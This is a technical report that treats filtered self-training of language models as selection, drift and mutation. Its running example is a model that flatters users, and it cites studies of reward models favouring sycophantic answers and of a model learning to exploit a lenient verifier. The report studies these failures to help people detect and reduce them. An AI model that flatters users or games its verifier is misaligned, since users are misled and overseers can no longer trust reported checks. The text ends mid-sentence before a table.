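# Selection and drift in filtered self-training: when an unwanted tendency is purged and when it persists

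## Self-training rounds and the terms borrowed from population genetics

Filtered self-training improves a language model by training it on text that the model itself has written. Developers have the model answer a large set of prompts, discard the answers that fail some check, train on the rest, and usually repeat the process with the new model. The method is cheap because nobody has to write the training answers by hand, and it suits mathematics and programming especially well because a program can check the answers. A model trained on its own outputs can pick up its own unwanted tendencies again, and the filter is the main protection against that. Population geneticists, who study how the frequencies of gene variants change over generations, have worked for nearly a century on a similar problem, in which parents pass on a slightly harmful variant and selection removes it a little at a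 time.

### One round, step by step

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, describe the loop in a very plain form. Their main test used 7,500 competition mathematics problems, and one round went like this:

1. The current model writes 32 answers to every problem, 240,000 in all. The sampling involves some randomness, so the 32 answers differ.
2. A program compares each final result with the known solution and scores the answer one or zero. The zeros go. Of the correct answers the researchers keep at most ten per problem, because easy problems would otherwise fill the training set.
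3. The researchers fine-tune a model on the kept answers, which means that they train it further on this small set until answers of that kind become more probable.
4. The fine-tuned model writes the answers for the next round.

The first three steps are usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and the method is still in use. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, ran it on a small model with a counting task, both as a single round and as a chain of three. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) applies the same chain of rounds to a quite different type of language model.

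Pipelines differ in which model they train each round. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the original model every time, so each round inherited from the last only through the text. Chaudhry continued training the model from the previous round. Restarting brings back any bad habit the original model had, however clean the recent data. Continuing lets a habit survive in the model's weights even when few of the kept answers show it.

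Filters also differ in how they select answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's developers drew 10 to 30 answers per prompt from the latest model and used a reward model, a second model that scores answers for quality, to pick the best one. This method compares answers with each other, whereas Singh and colleagues used a pass mark. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the literature poorly documents which prompts developers use, how they choose the reward model and how they order the stages.

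Published runs are short. Singh and colleagues stopped after three rounds, as did Chaudhry, and the Llama 3 developers stopped after six. One reason is that later rounds often add little. In Singh and colleagues' mathematics experiments, most of the improvement on test problems came in the first round. In their programming experiments, a second round lowered the test scores, which they attributed to overfitting on a small set of problems. Breeders and biologists can wait many generations for a weak selective force to have an effect, but these training loops ran for only three to six rounds.

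The number of outputs that survive the filter varies far more than the number of rounds. Chaudhry's single-round run, on problems of mixed difficulty, trained on 7,961 of the 19,200 answers the model wrote. The three-round version, on a narrower set of problems, used 7,828 in all. *AuXSpec* (2026), a project that trains a model to write formal specifications for programs, also ran three rounds. The round on problems from the programming site LeetCode accepted 2,268 of 5,239 attempts, which yielded 3,610 training samples (an accepted attempt can yield more than one). The last round accepted 1,444 of 3,208 but added only 521 samples, partly because the developers kept some of the accepted attempts out of this kind of training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a reasoning model trained with one stage of rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning, used far more samples. *A Review of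 DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that the rejection sampling stage used 600,000 reasoning samples that passed the filter, plus about 200,000 others from an earlier model or its training data.

So a kept sample can range from a few hundred outputs to most of a million, and the same filter will behave differently at those two sizes.

### A model that flatters in one answer out of twenty

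A tendency here means a model's lean towards some kind of behaviour, measured by the share of its outputs that show the behaviour. The running example is a model that flatters the user in 5% of its answers, for instance by calling an ordinary question brilliant or saying that a weak draft is nearly ready to publish. A person who tried the model a few times might never notice the flattery.

Flattery is a form of sycophancy, which *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) describes as endorsing a user's mistake or offering unwarranted praise. The 5% is an assumption, chosen because it is small and easy to calculate with. Measured rates of sycophancy depend heavily on the model and the test. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that three small open models dropped a correct answer 0.8%, 10.7% and 38.6% of the time when the user pushed back without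 giving a reason. This behaviour is different from flattery, but the rates suggest that 5% is not an odd choice. Sycophancy also does not seem to be going away by itself. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found that every model, on average, agreed with and flattered the participants, with no significant trend in either direction after 2024.

That does not prove that filtering fails, because the developer may never have filtered for flattery. A filter acts on flattery only if it rejects flattering answers more often than plain ones. A checker that compares a mathematical result with the right one passes a correct answer whether or not the answer opens by praising the question. Pulipaka and colleagues also separate correctness from flattery in their scoring rules, under which a model can get the main judgement right and still fail for praising the user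 too much.

Some developers filter for habits. In the early rounds of training Llama 3, its developers noticed too many emojis and exclamation marks in the data, and wrote rules to remove or clean the offending samples. For over-apologetic answers, they identified stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and adjusted the proportion of the data that contained them. Filtering may have been less effective in another case. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes a model that listens and speaks continuously, and that had inherited a habit of saying its private reasoning aloud, such as a remark that it needed to wait for the full sentence. The filter discarded 34% of the model's new outputs for this, while a broader detector flagged 61%. If the broader detector is right, and both figures describe the same sort of output, then a good part of what passed the filter still carried the habit into the next round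 of training.

### The borrowed terms

A gene can come in several versions, called alleles. *Structural Drift* (Crutchfield and Whalen, 2012) gives the example of Gregor Mendel's pea plants, whose flowers are white or violet depending on which alleles the plant inherited. Population geneticists track an allele's frequency, which is the fraction of the gene's copies in the population that are that allele. Three processes that change this frequency matter here.

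Selection is a consistent difference in how many offspring the carriers of different alleles leave. If plants with white flowers set slightly fewer seeds, year after year, white flowers become rarer. Selection depends on this difference between carriers, not on the overall death rate. Chaudhry's checker rejected 59% of the answers in the single-round run on mixed problems, but it would have exerted no selection on flattery if flattering and plain answers had failed equally often. A 5% share of flattering answers would then have stayed at 5% on average.

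Mutation is a change in a gene during copying that gives the offspring a different allele from the parent's. It can bring an allele back after selection has removed every copy.

Drift is change by chance. Crutchfield and Whalen explain it with a biased coin. You flip the coin several times, make a new coin whose bias equals the fraction of heads, and repeat with the new coin. Nothing systematically raises or lowers the bias, but it wanders because each new coin depends on the chance results of the previous flips. It wanders more when each round has fewer flips. Eventually the coin lands on heads every time or on tails every time. Geneticists call the first outcome fixation, when every member of the population carries the allele, and the second loss or deletion. Both are permanent without mutation.

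This report uses "drift" only in the genetic sense, to mean random change that comes from training on a finite sample. Machine-learning papers often use the word for any gradual movement of a model away from where it started, as Singh and colleagues do when explaining why they return to the original model in each round.

| Term in population genetics | Meaning in biology | Counterpart in the training loop |
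|---|---|---|
| Allele | One of the alternative versions of a gene | Whether an output shows the tendency: flattering or plain |
| Allele frequency | Fraction of gene copies that are of one version | Share: the fraction of outputs that flatter, 5% at the start |
| Generation | Parents produce offspring, which replace them | Round: generate, filter, train |
| Selection | Carriers of one allele consistently leave fewer offspring | The filter rejects flattering outputs more often than plain ones |
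| Mutation | Copying turns one allele into another | Reappearance: training turns some plain behaviour into flattery |
| Population size | Number of gene copies that make up a generation | Sample size: the number of outputs kept for training |
| Drift | Random change because each generation is a finite sample | Random change in the share because the kept outputs are a finite sample |
| Fixation | Every copy is of one version | Every output flatters |
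| Loss | No copy of that version remains | No output flatters |

The comparison in the last row is loose. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so a tendency almost never disappears completely, as an allele can. The practical goal is purging, which means reducing the tendency's share to a negligible level and keeping it there. The row on population size is also provisional, since the population could be defined as outputs, prompts or whole models.

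### Where the comparison came from

Linguists were the first to apply the idea of drift to learners who learn from other learners. A child learns a language from a finite number of sentences, spoken by people who learned it the same way, and others later learn from the child's sentences. Reali and Griffiths (2010), in *Words as alleles*, showed that a chain of learners who pass on word frequencies is mathematically equivalent to the Wright–Fisher model, the standard model of drift, in which each generation is a random draw from the one before. Blythe (2011) argued that drift should be the null model for language change, the explanation to rule out before anyone claims that speakers prefer one form to another. Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2022) cite several studies, the earliest from 2003, that found signs of drift in real languages, and they point out that chance affects rare words more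 strongly because learners meet fewer examples of them. Crutchfield and Whalen (2012) extended the argument from people to machines, using a chain of statistical models that each learned from the previous model's output.

Interest in the parallel with population genetics revived with work on model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when developers train successive models on model-written data. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) treated a language model's words as alleles and the disappearance of rare words as loss through drift. They said that researchers had largely overlooked the parallel, and pointed to existing versions of the Wright–Fisher model that include selection and mutation. Two later papers develop the mathematics much further. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) covers text that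 circulates in public, and *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) covers whole lineages of models.

Most of this work is about losing something rare and valuable, such as an uncommon word or a seldom-used skill. Less attention has gone to slight unwanted tendencies, where the developer wants to lose the rare thing and the problem is whatever preserves it. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) still lists as an open problem whether behavioural traits persist when models learn from one another's outputs several times.

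### Does a small advantage accumulate?

A developer who filters in every round is relying on repetition to make up for a filter that may miss a lot each time. The running example, with invented rates, shows when this is reasonable. Suppose filtering lowers the share of flattering answers by a tenth in each round, so that the first round takes it from 5% to 4.5%. If nothing works against the filter, the share falls to about 3.6% after three rounds and about 2.7% after six. Getting below 1% takes sixteen rounds, far more than the published runs described above used.

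Suppose also that each round of training turns one plain answer in 200 into a flattering one. Even this very low rate puts back nearly everything the filter removes, so the share of flattering answers settles just under 5% and stays there however long the loop runs.

Chance can outweigh the filter when the sample is small. The last round of *AuXSpec* added 521 kept samples, and a 5% share of those is about 26 flattering answers. The filter would remove two or three of them, but chance would commonly move the count by about five in either direction, so flattery could easily rise after a round in which the filter worked. Among 800,000 samples, the same filter would remove about 4,000 of 40,000 flattering answers, and chance would move the count by only about 200, provided that each sample is a separate draw.

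The cut of a tenth was an assumption. The actual cut depends on how often the filter removes flattering answers and how often it mistakenly removes plain ones.

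## How a filter's detection rate sets the strength of selection

Two numbers describe a filter that accepts or rejects each output. The detection rate, d, is the probability that the filter rejects an output that shows the tendency. The false alarm rate, f, is the probability that it rejects an output that does not. The calculation below uses both to find how far the share of flattering answers falls in one round. It assumes that the new model flatters exactly as often as its training data do, and that the sample is large enough to ignore chance.

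### Deriving the selection strength

Let x be the share of outputs that flatter. The filter passes a fraction 1 − d of the flattering answers and a fraction 1 − f of the plain ones, so the share among the answers it keeps is

x(1 − d) / [x(1 − d) + (1 − x)(1 − f)]

This expression is clumsy to apply round after round, and odds are easier. The odds of flattery are the number of flattering answers for every plain one: 5 to 95, or about 0.053, in the running example. Filtering multiplies the number of flattering answers by 1 − d and the number of plain ones by 1 − f, so it multiplies the odds by (1 − d)/(1 − f). Calling that factor 1 − s, as population geneticists do, and solving for s gives the selection strength:

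s = (d − f) / (1 − f)

After t rounds, the odds are the starting odds times (1 − s)^t. The filter removes every flattering answer when s is 1 and has no effect on flattery when s is 0.

A filter therefore selects against the tendency only to the extent that its detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate, however much it discards. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) analyses a case where these rates can become equal, because a model scores its own programs to decide which of them to train on. Once the model's acceptance rate is the same for every program it is likely to write, the loop is mathematically identical to one with no filter.

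Because the gap is divided by 1 − f, a small gap matters more when the filter is harsh. Suppose a checker as harsh as Chaudhry's, but not designed to catch flattery, rejected 59% of plain answers and 62% of flattering ones, perhaps because the flattering answers were wrong slightly more often. It would still select against flattery, with an s of 0.03/0.41, or 0.07. A lenient filter that rejected 5% and 8% would have the same gap but an s of only 0.03.

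Because s acts on the odds, even a good filter leaves a tendency common in the sample if it was common enough to begin with. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to wrong answers in mathematics, with f set to zero, and had people recheck answers that a verifier had accepted. Of the accepted answers, 28% were wrong on problems that needed two attempts to produce both an accepted and a rejected answer, 35% on problems that needed three or four, and 49% on problems that needed five to eight. The verifier may have been less accurate on the hard problems, but the formula predicts a rise even if its accuracy stayed the same, because more of the answers it judged were wrong.

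### A strong filter and a weak one

Suppose the model writes 10,000 answers, of which 500 flatter, and consider two filters that both have a false alarm rate of 5%.

The strong filter detects 80% of flattering answers. It lets through 100 of the 500 flattering answers and 9,025 of the 9,500 plain ones, so the flattering share falls to 100 in 9,125, or 1.1%. For this filter, s is 0.75/0.95, or 0.79. The odds of a flattering answer therefore fall by 79% each round, which brings the share to 0.23% after the second round and 0.05% after the third.

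The weak filter detects 6% of flattering answers. It lets through 470 of them and the same 9,025 plain ones, so the flattering share falls from 5% to 4.95%. Its s is 0.01/0.95, or 0.0105. After ten rounds the share is still 4.5%. Halving the odds takes about 66 rounds, and getting the share below 1% takes 156. The difference between the filters might be hard to guess from their discard rates alone, since the strong filter rejects 8.75% of the answers in the first round and the weak one 5.05%.

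A much weaker filter than the strong one can still work in a short run. With false alarms at 5%, cutting the share of flattery from 5% to below 1% in three rounds takes a detection rate of just over 45%. Doing it in six rounds takes about 28%. The cut of a tenth per round assumed earlier corresponds to a detection rate of about 15%. A filter can miss most of the flattery in each round and still get rid of it over several rounds, provided that training does not reintroduce any.

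Measured error rates for real filters come mostly from mathematics and programming, where researchers can check which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. The table converts three results from those studies into d, f and s, and applies them to a model that starts with 5% wrong answers.

| Filter | d | f | s | Share after one round | Share after three rounds |
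|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong example | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 1.1% | 0.05% |
| Weak example | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 4.95% | 4.85% |
| Rule-based mathematics checker | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Language model as verifier | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.2% | below 0.001% |

The reward model in the last row rejects 39% of correct answers, yet it selects more strongly than the language model that rejects 16%. When the detection rate is high, false alarms discard usable data but do little to weaken selection. These figures don't apply directly to flattery. Detection rates for flattery are probably lower, because a judge has to decide whether praise was deserved, whereas a mathematics checker usually has a correct answer to compare with.

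### Filters that keep the best outputs

Many filters, like the one used for Llama 3, rank outputs instead of passing or failing each one. Flattery is also usually a matter of degree. For a graded tendency, the change in its average is a more natural measure than the share of outputs the filter removes.

Suppose that the filter's scores and the degree of flattery both follow bell curves and that their relationship is linear. Keeping only the top-scoring fraction raises the average score by a certain number of standard deviations, which breeders call the selection intensity. It equals the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off divided by the fraction kept. The intensity is 0.50 when the filter keeps 70% of outputs, 0.80 when it keeps 50%, and 1.75 when it keeps 10%. Only part of this change carries over to flattery, depending on how closely the scores track it:

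shift in average flattery = selection intensity × correlation of score with flattery × standard deviation of flattery

The correlation is negative if the filter gives flattering answers lower scores. If it is zero, filtering doesn't reduce average flattery, however few answers are kept. Suppose that graders rate flattery from 0 to 10, that answers average 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and that the correlation is −0.2. Keeping the best half lowers the average by 0.24 points. Keeping the best tenth lowers it by 0.53, but the model has to write five times as many answers to yield the same amount of training data. Doubling the correlation to −0.4 and keeping the best half would lower the average almost as much, by 0.48, with no extra answers.

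The bell-curve assumption matters most for very selective filters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives an exact result for picking the best of N answers, whatever the distribution of scores. The change in a behaviour's frequency is N times the covariance between the behaviour and the answer's rank raised to the power N − 1, where rank runs from 0 to 1. When N is 30, an answer at the median has almost no weight, so the result depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring answers.

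A filter can therefore give flattering answers lower scores on average and still favour them when the cut-off is high. Suppose plain answers have scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while flattering answers have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A cut-off at 0 keeps 50% of the plain answers and 37% of the flattering ones, for an s of 0.26. A cut-off at 2 keeps 2.3% of the plain answers and 4.8% of the flattering ones, which roughly doubles the odds of flattery among the answers kept.

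### When the filter favours the tendency

When a filter rejects plain answers more often than flattering ones, s is negative and filtering spreads the tendency. For example, a judge might reject 40% of plain answers but only 20% of flattering ones, because praise makes an answer look more helpful. Then s is −0.33, and the odds of flattery rise by a third in each round. Starting from 5%, the share of flattering answers reaches 6.6% after one round, 11% after three and 23% after six.

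Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models for this bias. They took questions in which the user stated a false belief, and for each one generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then had a model answer the questions and kept the best-scoring of N answers. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the others. A single judge can thus have a negative s on some prompts and a positive s on others, and the overall effect depends on the mix of prompts. The researchers tested selection alone, without training a new model on the selected answers.

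Reward models learn from human choices, so one possible source of the bias is that people prefer to be agreed with. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak preference of this kind in three collections of human judgements. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. In much of the data, agreement was appropriate because the user was right. The direction of the preference sometimes depended on who was judging. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured agreeable answers by 23.4 points, while annotators in a collection that sampled from five countries favoured less agreeable answers by 2.3 points.

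Developers can also write the bias into an automated judge by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small model against scoring instructions that either stressed or played down each value. After 1,000 training steps, stressing the values had raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

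Evidence also suggests that such judges are not the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of training. Training on human or automated preferences increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it level or reduced it in the other five. The models were about as sycophantic before that stage as they were at the end. A negative s is therefore a risk to check for in a particular judge rather than one to assume of judges in general.

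### What theory predicts for repeated curation

The theory of filtered retraining took shape in 2024, when researchers were asking whether selection could prevent model collapse. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, modelled image generators whose users choose one picture from several, after which developers train the next generator on the chosen pictures. Each picture x has a reward r(x), and users choose a picture with probability proportional to e^r(x). If users choose from a very large number of pictures, one round changes the probability p(x) of each picture to

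p(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r)

If we read e^r(x) as the chance that a filter keeps x, this extends the share formula above from two kinds of output to any number. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. In the long run, only the outputs with the highest reward survive, and they keep the same proportions relative to each other as at the start.

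This result implies that a slight tendency to flatter can survive endless curation, though the paper does not discuss this. If some flattering answers tie with the best plain ones for the highest reward, flattery's share settles at whatever it was among the highest-reward answers in the original model, which could be more than 5%.

Their experiments with small images show how curation can select for something that nobody chose. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 images and the researchers kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the image showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate, as expected. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it picked, the proportions of the ten classes still diverged, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

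Mixing in real images kept the proportions roughly even, but later work found limits to that remedy. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data did not protect a generator against people who chose images maliciously. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) let users' tastes change as they saw more of the model's output. When the training data consisted entirely of curated outputs, whichever output had an early advantage eventually dominated. With enough reference data in every round, the system had a single stable outcome wherever it started. Reference data can also hinder purging, because any flattery in it reappears each round.

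Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) asked in *Beyond Model Collapse* how good a verifier has to be. They studied a simple classifier that learns from machine-written labels after a verifier has removed some of them. They proved that, with unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfectly accurate if the labels' error rate before filtering is below a breakdown point, and perfectly wrong if it is above. The breakdown point depends only on the ratio between the verifier's acceptance rates for wrong and right labels. That ratio is 1 − s in this report's terms, so the breakdown point is 1/(2 − s). Without a verifier it is 50%. The weak filter above would raise it to 50.3%, and the strong one to 83%.

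This is because the classifier learns the right rule as long as most of the surviving labels are right. A language model trained to imitate its data also reproduces the minority. Although flattery at 5% is far below any of these breakdown points, the theorem is no reason to expect it to disappear.

Their experiments tested the choice of verifier by fine-tuning Llama 2 on its own news summaries, selected in different ways. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but selecting with Llama 3 worked about as well as selecting at random. Selecting with Llama 2 itself worked better. A filter's strength depends on how well its scores separate good outputs from bad ones in the data being filtered, which a model's general ability predicts poorly.

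### Imperfect verifiers over many rounds

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found a result very close to the formula for s by studying reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that a verifier rewards and lowers that of others. In their model, the outcome depends on the verifier's acceptance rate for right answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones, which equals d − f. If this difference is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear. If it is zero, their share has no systematic trend, and if it is negative, they take over. Experiments on Python programming problems, with errors deliberately added to the verifier, showed the same change of direction at zero.

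In theory, filtering and retraining removes a rare tendency faster than reinforcement learning does. Filtering cuts the tendency's odds by the same proportion in every round. In Rad and colleagues' equations for reinforcement learning, progress slows as wrong answers become rare, because the model learns only from the outputs it produces. If the verifier sometimes rejects right answers, the share of wrong ones eventually shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, so halving it takes as many more steps as the run has already taken.

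One experimental result from Gupta and Joshi also fits the division by 1 − f. When d − f was 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 if the verifier mainly rejected correct programs by mistake, and 14.6 if it mainly accepted faulty ones. The formula for s predicts that order, since a higher false alarm rate gives a larger s for the same d − f. However, the gap is small, and the training method was not a filter.

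When a tendency varies by degree, a positive s may not eventually eliminate it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a verifier that accepts data close to its own estimate of the truth. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they proved that repeated retraining converges to the verifier's estimate, provided the verified sample keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the end point. If the verifier is slightly biased, the model can improve for a while and then level off or get worse. By the same logic, a judge that considers a little flattery ideal would reduce a gushing model's flattery to that level and keep it there.

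Yi and colleagues saw something similar when they retrained a generator of handwritten digits for 40 rounds. The generator improved rapidly and then levelled off with strong verifiers, but levelled off early or got worse with weaker ones. They also trained a small language model for 15 rounds on its best news summaries, and it too improved and then levelled off. That experiment is a weaker test of the theory because the filter compared the summaries with human-written ones and so had no obvious bias to pass on.

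All the calculations with s assume that d and f stay the same from round to round, but measurements suggest that they often do not. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. If its false alarm rate were 5% for both models, s would fall from 0.66 to 0.13.

Training can also lower a filter's detection rate. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained models on decimal arithmetic with verifiers designed to make mistakes. Random mistakes mostly slowed learning. When the verifier instead accepted any answer close to the right one, the model learned to give close answers. Within about 50 steps the verifier was accepting nearly all wrong answers, so its detection rate was almost zero. A filter can weaken in a similar way even if the model doesn't exploit it, because a self-training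 loop removes the errors its verifier can detect and keeps the rest (*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, 2026).

The acceptance rate may not reveal this. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied systems that revise a plan until a verifier approves it. They showed in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* that the approval rate can keep rising while the proportion of valid plans falls.

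## The balance between removal and reappearance

The weak filter described above lowers the share of flattering answers from 5% to 4.5% in ten rounds if training adds no new flattery. With the same filter, if each round of training also turns one plain answer in 1,000 into a flattering one, the share rises to 5.4% in ten rounds and eventually levels off at 9.5%. At that level, removal and reappearance cancel out, which geneticists call mutation–selection balance.

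### The result in genetics

The population geneticists J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright both concluded that mutation is usually too weak to hold selection back by much. Haldane (1932) argued in *Causes of Evolution* that mutation could not overcome even moderately strong selection. A few years later, Wright wrote in *Evolution in Populations in Approximate Equilibrium* that mutation generally keeps a population just short of the best state that selection could bring it to, though he allowed for special cases in which mutation drives a population from one such state to another against selection.

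Wright (1942), in *Statistical Genetics and Evolution*, gives the balance in a single line. Let q be the frequency of the favoured allele, s its advantage, and u the rate at which it mutates into the harmful one. The change in q per generation is then

sq(1 − q) − uq

The first term is the gain from selection and the second is the loss to mutation. They cancel when q = 1 − u/s, which leaves the harmful allele at a frequency of u/s. Wright put typical mutation rates at one in 100,000 per generation or lower, so even an advantage of 1% would keep the harmful allele to 0.1% or less.

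With mutation that rare, it was reasonable to expect selection to outweigh it. That may not hold in a training loop, because the weak filter has a selection strength of only about 0.01, and training could easily turn plain answers into flattery at a lower rate, such as one in 1,000, or a higher one, such as one in 50.

### Deriving the balance for a training loop

The reappearance rate, u, is the fraction of plain behaviour that training turns into flattery each round. As before, the calculation ignores chance and assumes the new model otherwise copies its training data exactly.

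Filtering comes first. If a share x of the model's answers flatter, plain answers make up (1 − x)/(1 − sx) of those the filter keeps. Training then turns a fraction u of that plain behaviour into flattery, so the next model's share of plain answers is

1 − x′ = (1 − x)(1 − u)/(1 − sx)

The share stops changing when 1 − u equals 1 − sx, which means that

x = u/s

The formula u/s is exact whenever u is smaller than s, and it gives flattery's share of the model's outputs before the next filtering. Roughly, it holds because flattery that appears in one round lasts about 1/s rounds on average before a filter of strength s removes it. With new flattery appearing at a rate of u per round, the share present at any time is about u times 1/s, or u/s.

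With u at 0.001, the strong filter (s = 0.79) holds flattery at 0.13% and the weak one (s = 0.0105) at 9.5%.

A model that starts below its balance gets worse. Suppose the developer uses the weak filter on a model that flatters in only 1% of its answers, or 1,000 out of 100,000. Filtering lowers the flattering share by the equivalent of about ten answers, and training then adds 99. The filter removes more in later rounds because there is more flattery to remove, and at 9.5% it removes as much as training adds, about 91 answers per 100,000. A developer who compared the data before and after filtering would see an improvement in every round, even as the model's flattery rose from 1% to 9.5%.

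Even a perfect filter cannot bring the model's share below u, because s cannot exceed 1. The filtered training data would contain no flattery, but the model trained on them would still flatter at the rate u. With the strong filter at its balance, about one in 3,700 of the kept answers flatters, compared with one in 790 of the answers the model writes. Estimating the model's rate of flattery from its training set would therefore understate it by a factor of almost five.

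The rejection rate is even less informative. Once the loop has reached its balance, the strong and weak filters both reject 5.1% of answers, although one model flatters 75 times as often as the other. This is because each filter at balance removes as much flattery as training adds, and training adds nearly the same amount in both loops. The weak filter catches a much smaller fraction of the flattering answers, but its model produces far more of them. Geneticists call this the Haldane–Muller principle, under which the damage that harmful mutations do to a population's average fitness depends on how often they arise and not on how harmful each one is. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, notes that the principle holds approximately in many cases but not all.

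### When reappearance outpaces the filter

If u is at least as large as s, the formula gives a flattery share of 100% or more, so the only possible balance is total flattery. The share of plain answers shrinks in every round because training converts plain behaviour into flattery faster than the filter can increase its share. Flattery eventually takes over unless something turns it back into plain behaviour.

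The weak filter meets this condition when u is 0.02. Starting from 5%, flattery rises past 50% after 38 rounds and past 90% after about 170. With the same u, the strong filter would bring flattery down to 2.5%.

To hold flattery at or below a target share, a filter needs an s of at least u divided by the target. With a target of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the filter must detect 14.5% of flattering answers when u is 0.001, 52.5% when u is 0.005, and all of them when u is 0.01. A developer whose filter is already good may therefore have no option but to reduce u.

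### How long the balance takes to arrive

The approach to balance takes about 1/s rounds when u is much smaller than s. The exact rule is again simplest in odds. Each round multiplies the distance between the current odds and the balance odds by (1 − s)/(1 − u). For the strong filter this factor is about 0.21, so the first round closes most of the distance. For the weak filter, with u at 0.001, the factor is 0.99, and closing half the distance takes 72 rounds.

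| Filter | u | Share at start | After 3 rounds | After 6 rounds | After 50 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.001 | 5% | 0.17% | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Strong | 0.02 | 5% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Weak | 0.001 | 1% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 4.4% | 9.5% |
| Weak | 0.001 | 5% | 5.1% | 5.3% | 6.8% | 9.5% |
| Weak | 0.001 | 20% | 19.7% | 19.5% | 16.3% | 9.5% |
| Weak | 0.02 | 5% | 10.4% | 15.3% | 58% | 100% |

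With a weak filter and a low u, the share of flattery after a run as short as the published ones depends mostly on where the model started. The models that begin at 1% and 20% are heading for the same share, but after six rounds the first has risen by only half a percentage point and the second has fallen by the same amount, so a developer could easily mistake either level for a stable one. Convergence takes even longer when u is close to s. With the weak filter and a u of 0.01, flattery would eventually reach 95%, but on a time scale of nearly 1,900 rounds.

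A short run therefore limits both the damage from a weak filter and the benefit. Three rounds with a u of 0.001 do little harm, but that is not evidence that thirty rounds would be safe.

### What reappearance means in a language model

Language models have no mechanism as specific as a gene-copying error, so u has to cover every way a model trained on plain answers can end up giving flattering ones.

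One source of reappearance is what the model learned before the loop began, such as the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues found before preference training. A few thousand filtered answers may not override a habit learned from far more text.

A model can also learn to flatter from answers that contain no flattery. If the kept answers are warm, or quick to agree with users who happen to be right, the model may learn to be warm or agreeable even where that amounts to flattery. In this case u depends on what else is in the training data, and a filter that removes only flattering answers does not lower it.

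New kinds of prompt can make an unwanted tendency appear more often even though training has not changed it. If the early rounds use mathematics problems and a later round asks for comments on people's poems, flattery may jump because the model has always flattered poets and the filter has never had such answers to remove. The jump happens once, unless the developer keeps adding new kinds of prompt.

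A developer could estimate u by having people remove every flattering answer from a training set, training on the rest, and counting how often the new model flatters on the usual prompts. The estimate would hold only for that starting model and that kind of data. Biologists can often treat a mutation rate as fixed, but u may change whenever the developer changes the training setup.

Data from outside the loop can remove flattery as well as add it. Wright showed that immigration has the same effect on gene frequencies as mutation in both directions. If a fraction m of each generation comes from a population where an allele has frequency y, immigration acts like mutation towards the allele at a rate of m × y and away from it at a rate of m × (1 − y). Suppose the developer replaces a tenth of the kept answers with human-written ones, of which 2% flatter. This is equivalent to a reappearance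 rate of 0.002 and a reverse rate of 0.098. The reverse rate is about nine times the weak filter's selection strength, so the outside data affect where the share of flattering answers settles far more than the filter does. In the takeover example, where u was 0.02, adding these data would make flattery level off at about 17%.

### Restarting from the original model or continuing from the last

The choice of which model to train each round affects the balance if training does not completely replace the old behaviour. Suppose that training takes a model nine-tenths of the way from its starting behaviour to that of the kept data, that the original model flatters in 5% of its answers, and that u is 0.001 on top of this. The flattering share then settles at these levels:

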